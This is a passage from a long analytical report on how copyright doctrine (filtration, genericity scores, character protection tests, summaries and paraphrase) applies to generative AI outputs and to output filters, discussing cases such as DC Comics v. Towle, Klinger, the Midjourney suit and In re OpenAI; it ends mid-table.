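If the incidents are protected, the program without the earlier story has to spell them out, and the score is 9,000 bits. If they are stock, both programs can use them as background, and the score falls to 200 bits. Neither story has changed, so in this example the ruling on what is protected decides the result. The formula cannot produce that ruling, so it has to be supplied as an input.

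With a good ruling, derivation similarity has advantages over edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. A copier can defeat edit distance by rearranging or translating a text. Edit distance would also indicate heavy copying between two identical lists of facts, but their derivation similarity would be close to zero because the facts are in the background.

Merger, the doctrine that denies protection to expression when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, needs no special rule. If there are only eight sensible ways to word a contest rule, a program can pick one of them with three bits, so having the plaintiff's version shortens the program very little.

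The formula can also protect an original arrangement of unprotected parts, which piece-by-piece filtration tends to discard. Every word of a novel is in the dictionary, but Scheffler and colleagues calculate that identifying each word by its position there would take about 19 or 20 bits. An English word carries only about 12 bits of information, by an estimate they take from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Putting a dictionary in the background therefore does not reduce the number of bits needed to reproduce the novel.

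The researchers apply the measure to six decided cases, including *Feist*, *Baker v. Selden*, *Altai* and the dispute over jeweled bee pins, and find that it agrees with the courts every time. This is weak evidence, because they reasoned about what the shortest programs would look like instead of writing and measuring them. In several cases they also assumed the decisive point. In *Altai*, for instance, they relied on the court's own finding that the unfiltered parts were dissimilar. The defendant won all six cases, so none of them shows that a high score is associated with infringement. The researchers leave it to the courts to set a cutoff.

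No algorithm can calculate the exact score for every pair of works. Scheffler and colleagues propose that each side in a court case submit a program, since each has a reason to make its own as short as possible. A developer checking an output has no opponent and would have to estimate both programs' lengths. The error in the difference between those lengths could easily be larger than the difference itself, especially for long works. The researchers do not propose to automate the legal decision, and they warn against using the score to decide infringement as a whole.

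### Scoring how common an element is

A judge can decide which elements are unprotected in one lawsuit, but a developer may need to know this for millions of works. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a generative model to find the unprotected elements. A model tends to reproduce the most frequent patterns in its training data, which the researchers call data-driven bias. If a model readily produces an element, it is probably common, and in their view copyright probably protects it weakly or not at all.

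To illustrate the bias, they trained a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 10,000 pictures of either two or ten circles, then generated 1,000 new pictures. The model sometimes drew other numbers of circles but favored two and ten.

In another experiment, the standard Stable Diffusion model filled in erased parts of real pictures. When a dog was erased from a photograph of a bench, the model drew an empty bench. When the apple that hides the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man* was erased, it drew men's faces, and mostly still did when given the painting's title. The result separates the common part of the picture, a man in a suit, from Magritte's unusual choice to hide his face.

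For text, the researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, all but the last word of some idioms. After "put words in someone's", it gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", its top choice was "yourself", at 0.37, rather than "ear". The researchers consider the findings consistent with copyright law, but the second result seems to count against the method, because "play it by ear" is also a stock phrase and a filter that relied on GPT-2's top choice would have missed it.

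A high probability is also ambiguous, because it can come from a phrase that thousands of writers use or from one text that appears thousands of times. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* that standard measures of memorization do not isolate expression either.

Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024), in *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, score whole images by how unusual they are. Their method uses textual inversion, which leaves the image model unchanged and searches for an artificial word that makes it draw a particular picture. They allow up to five such words, or tokens, and count how many the model needs to reproduce the image. An image that resembles much of the training data should need only one, while an unusual image should need several.

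For each number of tokens, they generate 20 images and use DreamSim to measure how much these differ visually from the original, with lower scores meaning a closer match. They also put the tokens into a new prompt that asks for a cat. If no cat appears, the tokens are probably fitted too closely to the original picture to be a useful measure of how familiar it is.

The clearest results come from models that the researchers trained themselves on colored shapes, because they knew exactly how often each combination appeared in the training data. They tested 20 images each of combinations that were common, rare or absent in that data. Most of the common ones needed one token, the rare ones typically needed two or three, and the absent ones generally needed four or five.

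The researchers tested Stable Diffusion on houses, art, sports photographs, animals and people. In the published examples, one token reproduced the common images with DreamSim scores of 0.28 to 0.43. The images a human expert had labeled original scored 0.60 to 0.77 with one token and 0.32 to 0.52 with five. Adding tokens did not always improve the score, as the animal picture labeled original scored 0.33 with four tokens but 0.52 with five. The score separates the two groups in these examples, but it looks too noisy to rank individual works.

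### The legal case for measuring genericity

The case for such scores is that courts already make similar judgments without data. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), who both also worked on the Magritte experiment, propose in *Copyright Regenerated* that generative AI assist in copyright disputes. Hacohen and colleagues argue that judges assess originality whenever they decide how much of a work to filter out and how close a copy must be to infringe. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens*, for example, a court let the defendant use the lyric "You've Got to Stand for Something" because it had become a cliché.

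The researchers argue that the doctrines behind these judgments are so vague that they often overprotect works and discourage lawful speech. A score based on millions of works could show that an element is common even though the judge and the plaintiff's expert had assumed it was original. The researchers would also like the Copyright Office to use such scores when it decides which AI-generated works to register, and copyright owners to use them in licensing negotiations.

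This is a good argument for letting courts see the evidence, but it does not show that frequency matches the legal line closely enough for a filter to rely on it.

### Common does not mean unprotected

Originality under *Feist* does not require rarity. Frequency is useful evidence that an element is stock, but relying on it leads to the wrong conclusion in some important cases.

Marvel's Spider-Man probably appears in a huge number of training images, and image models can draw him easily. A frequency score would class him as generic, although copyright protects him. Fame has the same effect on Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which Haviv and colleagues use as an example of a common image and which needs only one token. Anyone may copy that painting because it is old. An equally widely reproduced painting by a living artist would presumably also need one token, but it would still be under copyright.

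Hacohen and colleagues argue that when a model memorizes something because it is common in the culture, the memorization does not indicate infringement. But they acknowledge that a model trained on many derivatives of a protected work may produce another infringing derivative, even if the original was not in its training data. They raise this objection to a rival method, though it applies equally to their own.

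To correct distorted frequencies, they suggest that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated material from the training data. This would help with a thousand copies of one film poster, but not with a thousand different, lawful pictures of Spider-Man. Legally, it matters whether the repetition comes from many authors or from one. Many writers have created weary private detectives without copying any particular one, whereas every picture of Spider-Man derives from Marvel's character. Counting independent authors would fit the law better than counting appearances, but neither study does this, and it would require some record of who borrowed from whom.

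A frequency test also misclassifies rare material that nobody owns. A telephone number that appears in only one directory is still a fact. The bookkeeping system in *Baker v. Selden* was free to use however few people knew it. Bracha, a copyright scholar, argues that copyright has never covered an artist's general style, as opposed to specific works, and a style can be highly distinctive. The problem is worst for new ideas, because an idea is rarest when it is new. A filter that treats rare elements as protected would block new ideas just when people most want to discuss them.

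Hacohen and colleagues accept that copyright never covers facts, however unusual. A genericity score therefore has to be combined with a separate check for facts, ideas and methods, which requires solving most of the original problem of separating ideas from expression.

Skewed training data causes further errors. A motif that is standard in one country's folk art may look original to a model that has seen little of it. Developers also deliberately change how often some material appears in the data. Wei and colleagues report that the Pile, the dataset used to train the open-source Pythia models, repeats some high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. This repetition could make a phrase from Wikipedia look more generic even though people use it no more often. Hacohen and colleagues say that datasets should be comprehensive, and Haviv and colleagues list the quality and diversity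 of the data among their method's main limitations.

Finally, protection changes over time, while a trained model reflects data collected before training. Hacohen and colleagues propose updating the data periodically. That should catch new clichés but not expired copyrights, because the number of copies of a book does not change on the day its copyright ends, though a developer can look up that date.

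The researchers' broadest reply is that they offer the score as evidence for courts and policymakers, not as a verdict. They also criticize output filters for turning a flexible legal standard into a rigid rule. This reply fairly defends using the score in court, but a filter that runs during generation must release or block each output, usually without a judge to consider the exceptions. Genericization, which steers outputs toward common versions of what the user asked for, has the same weakness if it relies on frequency alone.

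The developer could more safely use the score to suggest which elements to filter out, then check those elements against lists of protected characters and works still under copyright, and check the remaining elements for facts and methods. The score may also help estimate how thick a work's protection is, since a work made mostly of common elements often gets only thin protection. A wrong score is less likely to decide the outcome by itself in either of these uses.

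### When the machine supplies the expression

The discussion so far has assumed that the earlier work has a human author whose expression a court can look for. Lemley argues that generative AI undermines this assumption by reversing the usual division of labor. Anyone may paint a comet over a beach at sunset, and copyright traditionally protects the painter's choice of colors, composition and brushstrokes. Someone who asks an image generator for the same scene supplies the idea, and the model produces nearly everything that copyright would normally protect.

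Because of this reversal, Lemley considers similarity between AI outputs weak evidence of copying. If two users each ask the image generator Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach, the pictures may well look alike, but the users have only an idea in common, and the other similarities come from the model.

Lemley thinks the most plausible response is to protect the creativity in sufficiently detailed prompts. That protection would be very thin, because it would not cover the ideas in the prompt or the expression that the model added. Only a few details near the border between the two would be left, and even those may be hard to trace, because most systems add randomness, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. The alternative is to leave AI-generated works unprotected. Lemley expects that copyright would then matter less and less as more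 creative work involves AI.

The law has since moved partway toward excluding the machine's contribution from protection. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality in Human*, reports that the D.C. Circuit denied protection to fully autonomous machine outputs in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and that the Copyright Office asks who determined a work's "expressive particulars". Guan considers the Office's test crude and poorly suited to works that a person and a model develop together over many rounds.

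Lemley's argument does not change how a system should treat a novel that a person wrote, but for a work made partly with AI, filtration also has to remove the machine's contribution. Description length and frequency cannot identify that contribution, because two identical pictures would get the same scores even if a person painted one and a model generated the other from a six-word prompt. A developer who adds such works to a reference set would need records of how each was made, because the finished files may not show it.

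## Deciding when a character is protected

A character is harder for a court to locate than a copied sentence or pose, because audiences build it up from many scenes and no single passage or frame contains all of it. A new drawing of Bart Simpson on a ski slope may infringe even if it matches no frame of *The Simpsons*. The Copyright Act does not mention characters among the works it protects, so judges have made the rules, and they have changed them several times.

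### From Malvolio to James Bond

In *Nichols*, the *Abie's Irish Rose* case, Judge Hand used *Twelfth Night* to explain when a character is protected. If Shakespeare's play were under copyright, another playwright might infringe by imitating Malvolio closely, but not merely by writing a vain steward who falls for his mistress. Hand concluded that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted", applying to characters the levels of generality he had applied to plots. Nichols lost on the characters too, because the two fathers in the case were stock comic figures and the young lovers were barely drawn.

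The Ninth Circuit was much stricter in 1954. Dashiell Hammett had sold Warner Bros. rights in his novel *The Maltese Falcon* and later let a radio series use its detective, Sam Spade, in new stories. Warner sued and lost. The court held that selling one story did not stop Hammett from using its characters in others. It also suggested that copyright covers a character only when the character "really constitutes the story being told", and not when he is "only the chessman in the game of telling the story". The decision left Hammett free to keep writing about Spade, even though the rule seems bad for authors.

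This test remains an alternative route to protection. Judge McKeown, in *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co* (2020), called it a high bar because few characters dominate a work so much that the work becomes a character study.

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. American Honda* (1995), the trial judge found that James Bond was probably protected both as the story being told and under a looser test, which asks how fully the author has developed the character. The case concerned a car commercial that never named Bond. In it, a well-dressed couple in a Honda flee a helicopter, a villain with metal arms lands on the roof, and the driver releases the roof and sends him flying. After MGM objected, Honda changed the couple's British accents to American ones and made the music less like the Bond theme, but the judge still blocked the commercial.

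The judge relied on traits that Bond keeps from film to film: cold-bloodedness, overt sexuality, martinis "shaken, not stirred", marksmanship, a license to kill, physical strength and sophistication. The law firm Jenner & Block (2015) quotes his reasoning that many actors can play Bond because his "specific qualities remain constant".

Most of those traits describe fictional spies in general, and Hand had dismissed a similar list of adjectives in *Nichols*. A program that looked for sophistication and physical strength would match many other thriller heroes. The traits identify Bond only in combination, and the martinis and the license to kill help most. A filter that searched for Bond's name would not have flagged the commercial.

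### The Batmobile test

The Ninth Circuit now uses a three-part test for characters in comics, television and film, which comes from Judge Ikuta's opinion in *DC Comics v. Mark Towle* (2015). Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, and sold them for about $90,000 each. He copied the versions in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, which DC's licensees had made and which looked different from the cars in the comics. To qualify for protection, a character must:

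1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities;
2. be developed enough to be recognizable whenever it appears, with consistent, identifiable traits, although its appearance may change;
3. be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression, which rules out a magician in standard magician's clothes.

The phrase about physical and conceptual qualities comes from a 1978 case in which underground cartoonists had put Disney characters into a drug-taking counterculture. The court reasoned that a comic-book character is more likely to contain unique expression than a purely literary one. Characters in novels are therefore still harder to protect in the Ninth Circuit than characters an audience can see.

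The Batmobile passed all three parts of the test. It almost always has bat-like features, it always helps Batman fight crime, and it carries the latest weapons and gadgets. Towle objected that it appears in a 1988 comic as an armored tank with a rocket launcher, and that in the film it can shed its bodywork to become a "Batmissile". Ikuta compared these variations to costume changes, like Bond's from swimming trunks to a tuxedo.

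Towle's lawyer complained after the ruling that the replicas copied none of the character's attributes. "These automobiles don't fight crime," he said, according to Above the Law. The court had relied on the crime-fighting to decide that the Batmobile was a protected character, and had then found infringement in replicas that only looked like it. A picture of the Batmobile parked in a garage, like the replicas, shows only the car's appearance, so an image filter needs information about how the car behaves in the stories to determine whether the character is protected.

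Towle also wanted a jury to decide whether the car was distinctive enough, but the court decided that question itself because nobody disputed the relevant facts. It skipped the usual comparison for substantial similarity because Towle admitted copying the car. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much of a character an output must show before it infringes.

### Two refusals

Denise Daniels, an expert on children's emotional development, created the Moodsters, five color-coded creatures that each represent an emotion. She pitched them to several companies, including Disney. Disney's 2015 film *Inside Out* is about five emotions that live in a girl's mind. Daniels sued, and McKeown's panel upheld the dismissal of her claim.

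Little about the Moodsters stayed the same except their use of colors to represent emotions, which is an idea rather than protected expression. In a 2005 pitchbook and a 2007 pilot episode, they look like insects with glowing antennas. The toys that reached stores in 2015 are round little bears in detective hats. The angry red character was named Roary, then Rizzi, then Razzy.

The toys counted against Daniels even though her team designed them after Disney had started work on the film. Haviv and colleagues note that characters can gain protection as their authors develop them, but *Daniels* suggests that a redesign can also weaken a claim. A developer who keeps a list of protected characters would have to review a character's entry whenever it appears in a new film or toy line. The pitchbook and pilot remained under copyright, so a model that reproduced a frame of the pilot could infringe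 even though the Moodsters are not protected as characters.

The other refusal also involved a car. "Eleanor" is the code name for the Ford Mustangs that thieves target in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, and it also appears in three related films. Denice Halicki, who owns the copyrights in the first three films and the merchandising rights to the car in the 2000 remake, claimed that custom Mustangs licensed by Carroll Shelby's company infringed the copyright in Eleanor. Judge Kernodle's opinion in *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki* (2025) rejected the claim on all three parts of the test.

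The panel counted eleven Eleanors, including a yellow and black one, a gray and black one and a rusty one with no paint. The films' heroes do all the driving, and the panel thought the car was closer to a prop than a character. Halicki suggested that the rusty Eleanor stalls because it is jealous of the hero's girlfriend, who is in the car. The panel replied that a reasonable viewer would blame the car's poor condition. Halicki also described Eleanor as hard to steal, but the thieves took most of the Eleanors with little difficulty.

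In 2008 another Ninth Circuit panel had considered the original film and the remake and suggested that Eleanor met much the same criteria. Ikuta relied on that passage when she ruled that copyright protected the Batmobile. The trial judge in the later Eleanor case found that the car had physical and conceptual qualities but lacked consistent traits and distinctiveness. Kernodle's panel treated the 2008 passage as a side remark and found that the car met none of the criteria. A developer using Eleanor as a test case would have three different sets of answers to choose from.

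Coates, Wax and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear Halicki's appeal. They argued that *Feist* requires only a modicum of creativity, so courts have no basis for requiring a character to be "especially" distinctive. But *Feist* sets the threshold for protecting a work, and protection for a character also covers entirely new stories and pictures, which may justify a stricter test.

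Halicki's lawyers also warned that no inanimate object in a film, not even the Death Star from *Star Wars*, could now be protected. This looks exaggerated. Kernodle wrote that speech and sentience are only two of many qualities that can make something a character, and an object that fails as a character may be protected in another way. The trial judge in *Towle*, for example, had also treated the Batmobile as a sculptural work.

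Their point about other courts matters more to a developer. They say that the Second, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits protect a character to the extent that it differs from a stock one, and don't apply the Ninth Circuit's three requirements. They also quote Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit, who said of the Sam Spade ruling, "That decision is wrong". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Petition Seeking Review of Ninth Circuit's 'Gone in 60 Seconds'* (2025). A service that operates nationwide therefore cannot assume that a character is free to use just because it fails the Ninth Circuit's test.

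### Writing the test as a checklist

The table turns the test into checks that a program could run. It adds a character described only as a "video-game plumber", a phrase a user might type into an image generator.

| Check | What the program needs | Batmobile | Eleanor | "Video-game plumber" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qualities | One picture | Yes | Yes | Only once someone draws one |
| Conceptual qualities, such as will, emotion or personality | The stories, and an interpretation of them | Yes, including loyalty to Batman | No | None in the phrase |
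| Consistent, identifiable traits | Every appearance of the character | Yes | No | None except the job |
| Especially distinctive | Knowledge of the genre, and a value judgment | Yes | No, a stock sports car | No |

Physical qualities are the only ones a program can easily check. In 2015 a program could probably have found conceptual qualities in any drawn character too, because the Batmobile's appearances in comics and on screen were enough for the court in *Towle*. Kernodle's panel gave conceptual qualities the same weight as physical ones, so a program now has to interpret the story. A language model could list the scenes in which Eleanor's engine fails, but someone still has to decide whether the failures show that the car is jealous or are just mechanical faults.

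A character's consistency is judged across the whole series. Halicki wanted the court to consider only the remake's Eleanor, but the panel replied that its precedents require it to consider every work in which a character appears. A developer's reference set would therefore need to record each character's appearances, including licensed toys and television versions, rather than just a few famous pictures.

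The answer also depends on how generally the program describes the character. The Batmobile is consistent but ordinary when described as a hero's fast car. A tank with a rocket launcher is distinctive, but the Batmobile takes that form in only one of the comics before the court. It passes the checks for both consistency and distinctiveness when described as a bat-themed crime-fighting car with exceptional weapons. For Eleanor, "a Mustang that the hero drives in a police chase" is too common, and the details that would make the car distinctive change from one Eleanor to the next.

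A program could search for a suitable level of generality by generating many descriptions of a character and keeping any that fit nearly all of its appearances and very few other characters. Courts have not set cutoffs for either test, but they have offered hints. The Batmobile was still consistent even though it once appeared as a tank. Damage was not a consistent trait of Eleanor when fewer than half of the cars ever showed any.

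Deciding whether a character is distinctive requires a value judgment even when the facts are complete. The Shelby cars reproduced ten of the twelve design features that Halicki's lawyers attribute to the remake's Eleanor, and the lawyers say this is undisputed. They believe those features make the car unique, but the panel saw it as one of many sports cars in action films.

A character's popularity is a poor measure of its originality, though a developer might be tempted to use it as one. Halicki's lawyers complain that courts already confuse the two. When the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a masked magician in 2003, it mentioned that his only video had sold about 17,000 copies.

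The plumber rightly fails the test, because anyone may draw a plumber for a game. But an image model that receives those words may well draw Nintendo's Mario, with his red cap, mustache and blue overalls, and Mario would almost certainly pass. A prompt filter that applied the test to the user's words would approve the request and miss the infringing picture. The program has to recognize the character in the output first and then look up whether that character is protected. It also has to decide how to treat a near miss, such as a bearded plumber in a green cap, which *Towle* does not help with.

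As with software, a developer can do much of this work in advance by researching each well-known character once, storing its appearances and traits, and having a lawyer judge how distinctive it is. That should work for Batman or Darth Vader, but it will miss many characters from small publishers, even though those characters' owners have the same rights.

### Characters that are partly free

*Towle* treats a character as one thing that persists through many versions. When copyrights begin to expire, courts have to separate the versions again.

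The leading case is *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014). Leslie Klinger was co-editing a book of new Sherlock Holmes stories when the estate demanded a license fee. The copyrights in all but ten of Arthur Conan Doyle's Holmes stories had expired. The estate argued that Holmes was a complex character whom Doyle had kept developing to the end, so he should stay protected until the last copyright expired. Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, held that anyone could use Holmes and Watson as they appear in the public-domain stories. The remaining copyrights covered only what the last ten stories had added, such as Holmes coming to like dogs and the fact that Watson has been married twice.

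All of the Holmes stories are now out of copyright in the United States, but Mickey Mouse presents the same problem. The cartoon *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the American public domain in 2024. Mickey's white gloves, which first appeared in a 1929 cartoon, followed in 2025. The sorcerer's apprentice from *Fantasia* (1940), in his robe and pointed hat, stays under copyright through 2035. Disney's trademarks do not expire on these dates.

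A similarity score for the whole picture handles this badly. The 1928 Mickey and the *Fantasia* Mickey have much the same ears, face and build, so a lawful drawing of the older mouse would score as a close match to the protected one. A filter that allowed "Mickey Mouse" from 2024 would wrongly allow the protected *Fantasia* version too. The program needs a date for each feature so that it can ignore those whose copyright has expired and check the output for protected additions.

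Not every later addition is protected. McKeown noted in *Daniels* that color by itself is generally not copyrightable, so giving the 1928 Mickey red shorts probably makes no difference. Holmes's fondness for dogs is less clear. Posner was willing to assume that it was original enough to protect, but it is also close to an idea, since any writer might give a detective a dog. Even though the dates are a matter of record, someone has to judge whether each addition is protected.

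Ikuta explained in *Towle* that the maker of a licensed adaptation owns only what the adaptation adds, and the original owner keeps its rights in everything carried over. DC could therefore sue over copies of a television car that it had not designed. A reference set that listed each film or series under its producer alone could omit the owner of the underlying character.

### Sag's Snoopy problem

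Generative models are particularly likely to reproduce characters. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, called this the "Snoopy problem" in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). He argues that the more abstractly copyright protects something, the more likely a model is to copy it.

Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*, appears in many pictures, often with his name in the caption. The poses and backgrounds vary, but he is always a white dog with black ears and a large nose. A model trained on these pictures learns to associate the name with these constant features. It can then draw Snoopy in a new scene without having memorized any particular picture of him.

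The features that stay constant are also what character copyright protects. Under *Towle*, a character needs consistent traits that distinguish it from others to be protected, and a model easily learns such traits from enough examples. Removing duplicate files from the training data does little to prevent this, as with the many lawful pictures of Spider-Man. Comparing an output with individual training images may not help either, because a picture of Snoopy on a surfboard may not resemble any of them closely enough to be flagged.

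The same consistency should make famous characters easier to detect. A recognition model can learn to identify Snoopy in any pose from the features that the generator learned. But recognition cannot show whether the character is protected, or whether a white dog with black ears is Snoopy or just a dog.

### The studios' suit against Midjourney

American courts may soon have to apply these rules to an image generator. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in 2025, Warner Bros. later filed its own suit, and the court has combined the cases. The characters at issue include Superman, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The studios object to both the training and the pictures of their characters that users can generate. Midjourney's main defense is fair use.

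As of mid-October 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether Midjourney's pictures are substantially similar to the studios' characters. The American case has so far been mostly about evidence and who is liable for what users generate. Chinese courts have already found infringement in generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

Midjourney wants to know how the studios use AI because it thinks their practices would support its fair use defense. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected the broader requests. Midjourney asked for a review of that decision.

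In July Midjourney also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited such claims against internet providers. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

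Meanwhile, the studios will get the training data. On 29 September the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the transfer includes captions and other metadata. These records could settle whether Midjourney had access to the studios' pictures. The captions may show how often Midjourney trained its models on pictures labeled with a character's name, which would be direct evidence about the Snoopy problem.

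The case could still produce little new law on characters. Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny should easily pass the *Towle* test, so Midjourney has little reason to dispute that they are protected. If the court accepts the fair use defense for both the training and the outputs, it may not need to decide how closely a generated picture must resemble a character to infringe.

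## Handling summaries, plots and paraphrase

An output can copy a novel's plot without repeating any of its sentences, just as a new drawing of Snoopy can infringe without matching any earlier picture. The simplest way to check text is to look for matching words, which can miss this kind of copying.

### What word matching catches

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by book authors, explains how ChatGPT screens its output for copied passages. Comparing every output with hundreds of billions of words of training data would be impractical, so OpenAI first ran tests to find passages that its models were prone to repeat. It put those passages into a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can quickly check whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The filter screens text as the model generates it. OpenAI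 uses it as a last safeguard, after removing repeated passages from its training data and training its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs for text from the authors' 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors searched a larger, partly overlapping sample and found 31. Their expert also tried to force the models to repeat the books, mostly by giving them a passage and telling them to continue it word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest stretch he obtained was 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel.

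These numbers are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely copied these books literally, at least in the models at issue (GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini). But they are weak evidence about summaries, because a summary in new words shares no long run of words with the book, so neither search would have counted it. The authors' complaint about ChatGPT's outputs mainly concerns summaries of their novels and outlines for sequels.

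### Two rulings by one judge

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, has ruled on summaries of both news and fiction, with opposite results.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom that publishes *Mother Jones*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft partly over what it called "abridgments" of its articles. In April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York held that the abridgments were not substantially similar to the articles as a matter of law. He dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the newsroom cannot file them again in that court.

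In July 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the authors' claims about outputs. It argued that their complaint did not quote any ChatGPT output, and that a summary does not infringe just because it is accurate. MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* quotes the company's example, "The butler did it", which summarizes the last chapter of Mary Roberts Rinehart's novel *The Door*.

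In October Stein refused to dismiss the claims. By then the authors had given him examples of outputs, and he focused on a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He applied the more discerning observer test, which disregards unprotected elements. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, he wrote that such an observer "could easily conclude" that the summary was substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He thought a jury could find the same of the sequel outline, which used Martin's setting, plot and characters.

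OpenAI argued that these outputs were like the news summaries. Stein answered in a footnote, quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), that the news summaries "merely summarized non-copyrightable elements", such as facts, and differed from the articles "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure".

Only the point about facts separates the two cases. A summary of a long novel, like a summary of a news article, differs from the original in length and sentence structure. By OpenAI's count, *A Game of Thrones* has 305,507 words, so a 600-word summary would be about 0.2 percent as long. But anyone may retell the events in a news article because they happened. Martin invented the events in his novel, so a retelling in entirely new words can still copy his expression. This is the second level in the table for *Abie's Irish Rose*,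 where detailed incidents are probably protected whatever words a copier uses.

The amount of detail matters too. *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Stein's remark that most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed" than the two he discussed. He did not decide whether any of those could infringe, since two examples were enough for the claim to proceed. The line for fiction therefore falls somewhere between "The butler did it" and the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, and his ruling doesn't narrow it down.

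The sequel outline shows why comparing plots is not enough either. A sequel has to depart from the original plot, so a program that only matched incidents would probably understate how much of Martin's work the outline contains. It would also need to recognize his characters and setting.

Stein's reasoning is weak where it relies on themes, because themes are ideas and a more discerning observer is supposed to disregard them. "Tone and feel" is also close to the phrase that two Ninth Circuit judges criticized in the tattoo case. His conclusion probably doesn't depend on either, because a detailed copy of the plot and characters would be enough to send the case to a jury.

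### What the October ruling left open

Stein decided only that a reasonable jury could find the outputs similar, and no jury has yet considered the question. He also said he was not suggesting any view on fair use.

OpenAI has since argued that the summaries do not harm the market for the books. It calls them "short, high-level factual recitations" and compares them to the free ones on Wikipedia and Goodreads. It says nobody who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would choose a short summary instead. It also points out that Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books.

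Calling a plot summary "factual" is misleading. A character's death in chapter ten is not a fact under *Feist*, because the novelist made it up. The argument about the market is much better. Someone who copies protected expression can still have a fair use defense if the copy does not substitute for the original, and most plot summaries are poor substitutes for novels.

Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial. He approved 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), and the motions were still pending a few days later. His decision may not address summaries in much detail. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks judgment on the downloading and distribution of the authors' books and their use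 in training, but not on the outputs. OpenAI contends that a claim about any particular output would need its own analysis, which Stein can leave for later.

### When a news summary copies too much

Fourteen news publishers, including Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and Politico, have had more success with a different set of summaries. They sued the Canadian AI company Cohere over its Command models, and Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the claim about "substitutive summaries". Judge McMahon, who sits in the same court as Stein, refused in her *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (November 2025).

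Cohere argued that Command put the facts into new sentences, and that its summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure", the same features Stein had listed in April. McMahon agreed that Cohere could republish the facts. But the publishers had submitted 75 examples, alleging that 50 included verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. When a user asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", for instance, Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. McMahon thought a jury should consider the matter.

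Her decision is consistent with Stein's April ruling. Both judges treated the facts as free to use, but they reached different results because Command's outputs allegedly also took the articles' wording and organization. As with the October ruling, the court decided only whether the claim could go ahead.

The Second Circuit has no percentage threshold for substantial similarity. Cohere argued otherwise, citing *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, an older case about a business that copied text from news articles. It said the case showed that copying about 20 percent of an article generally does not make a work substantially similar, while copying well over half usually does. McMahon pointed out that the Second Circuit had expressly declined to set any such rule, because "It is not possible to determine infringement through a simple word count". Courts in that circuit consider both how much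 the defendant copied and how important it was, so a filter that allows anything under 20 percent would not guarantee that a developer avoids infringement.

### One story, four outputs

Suppose that the following is a complete, very short story.

> Every night Marta wound the station clock back four minutes, so that her brother, who was always late, would catch the last train home. The winter he died, she kept winding. On the first night of spring she let the clock run true, and a stranger with her brother's suitcase missed the train.

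The table compares it with four possible outputs. The last column shows what would change if the same text were a newspaper report of a real event.

| Output | Longest run of shared words | If the story is fiction | If it is a news report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated sentence:** If the speeches ended early, the guests would catch the last train home. | 6 | Free | Free |
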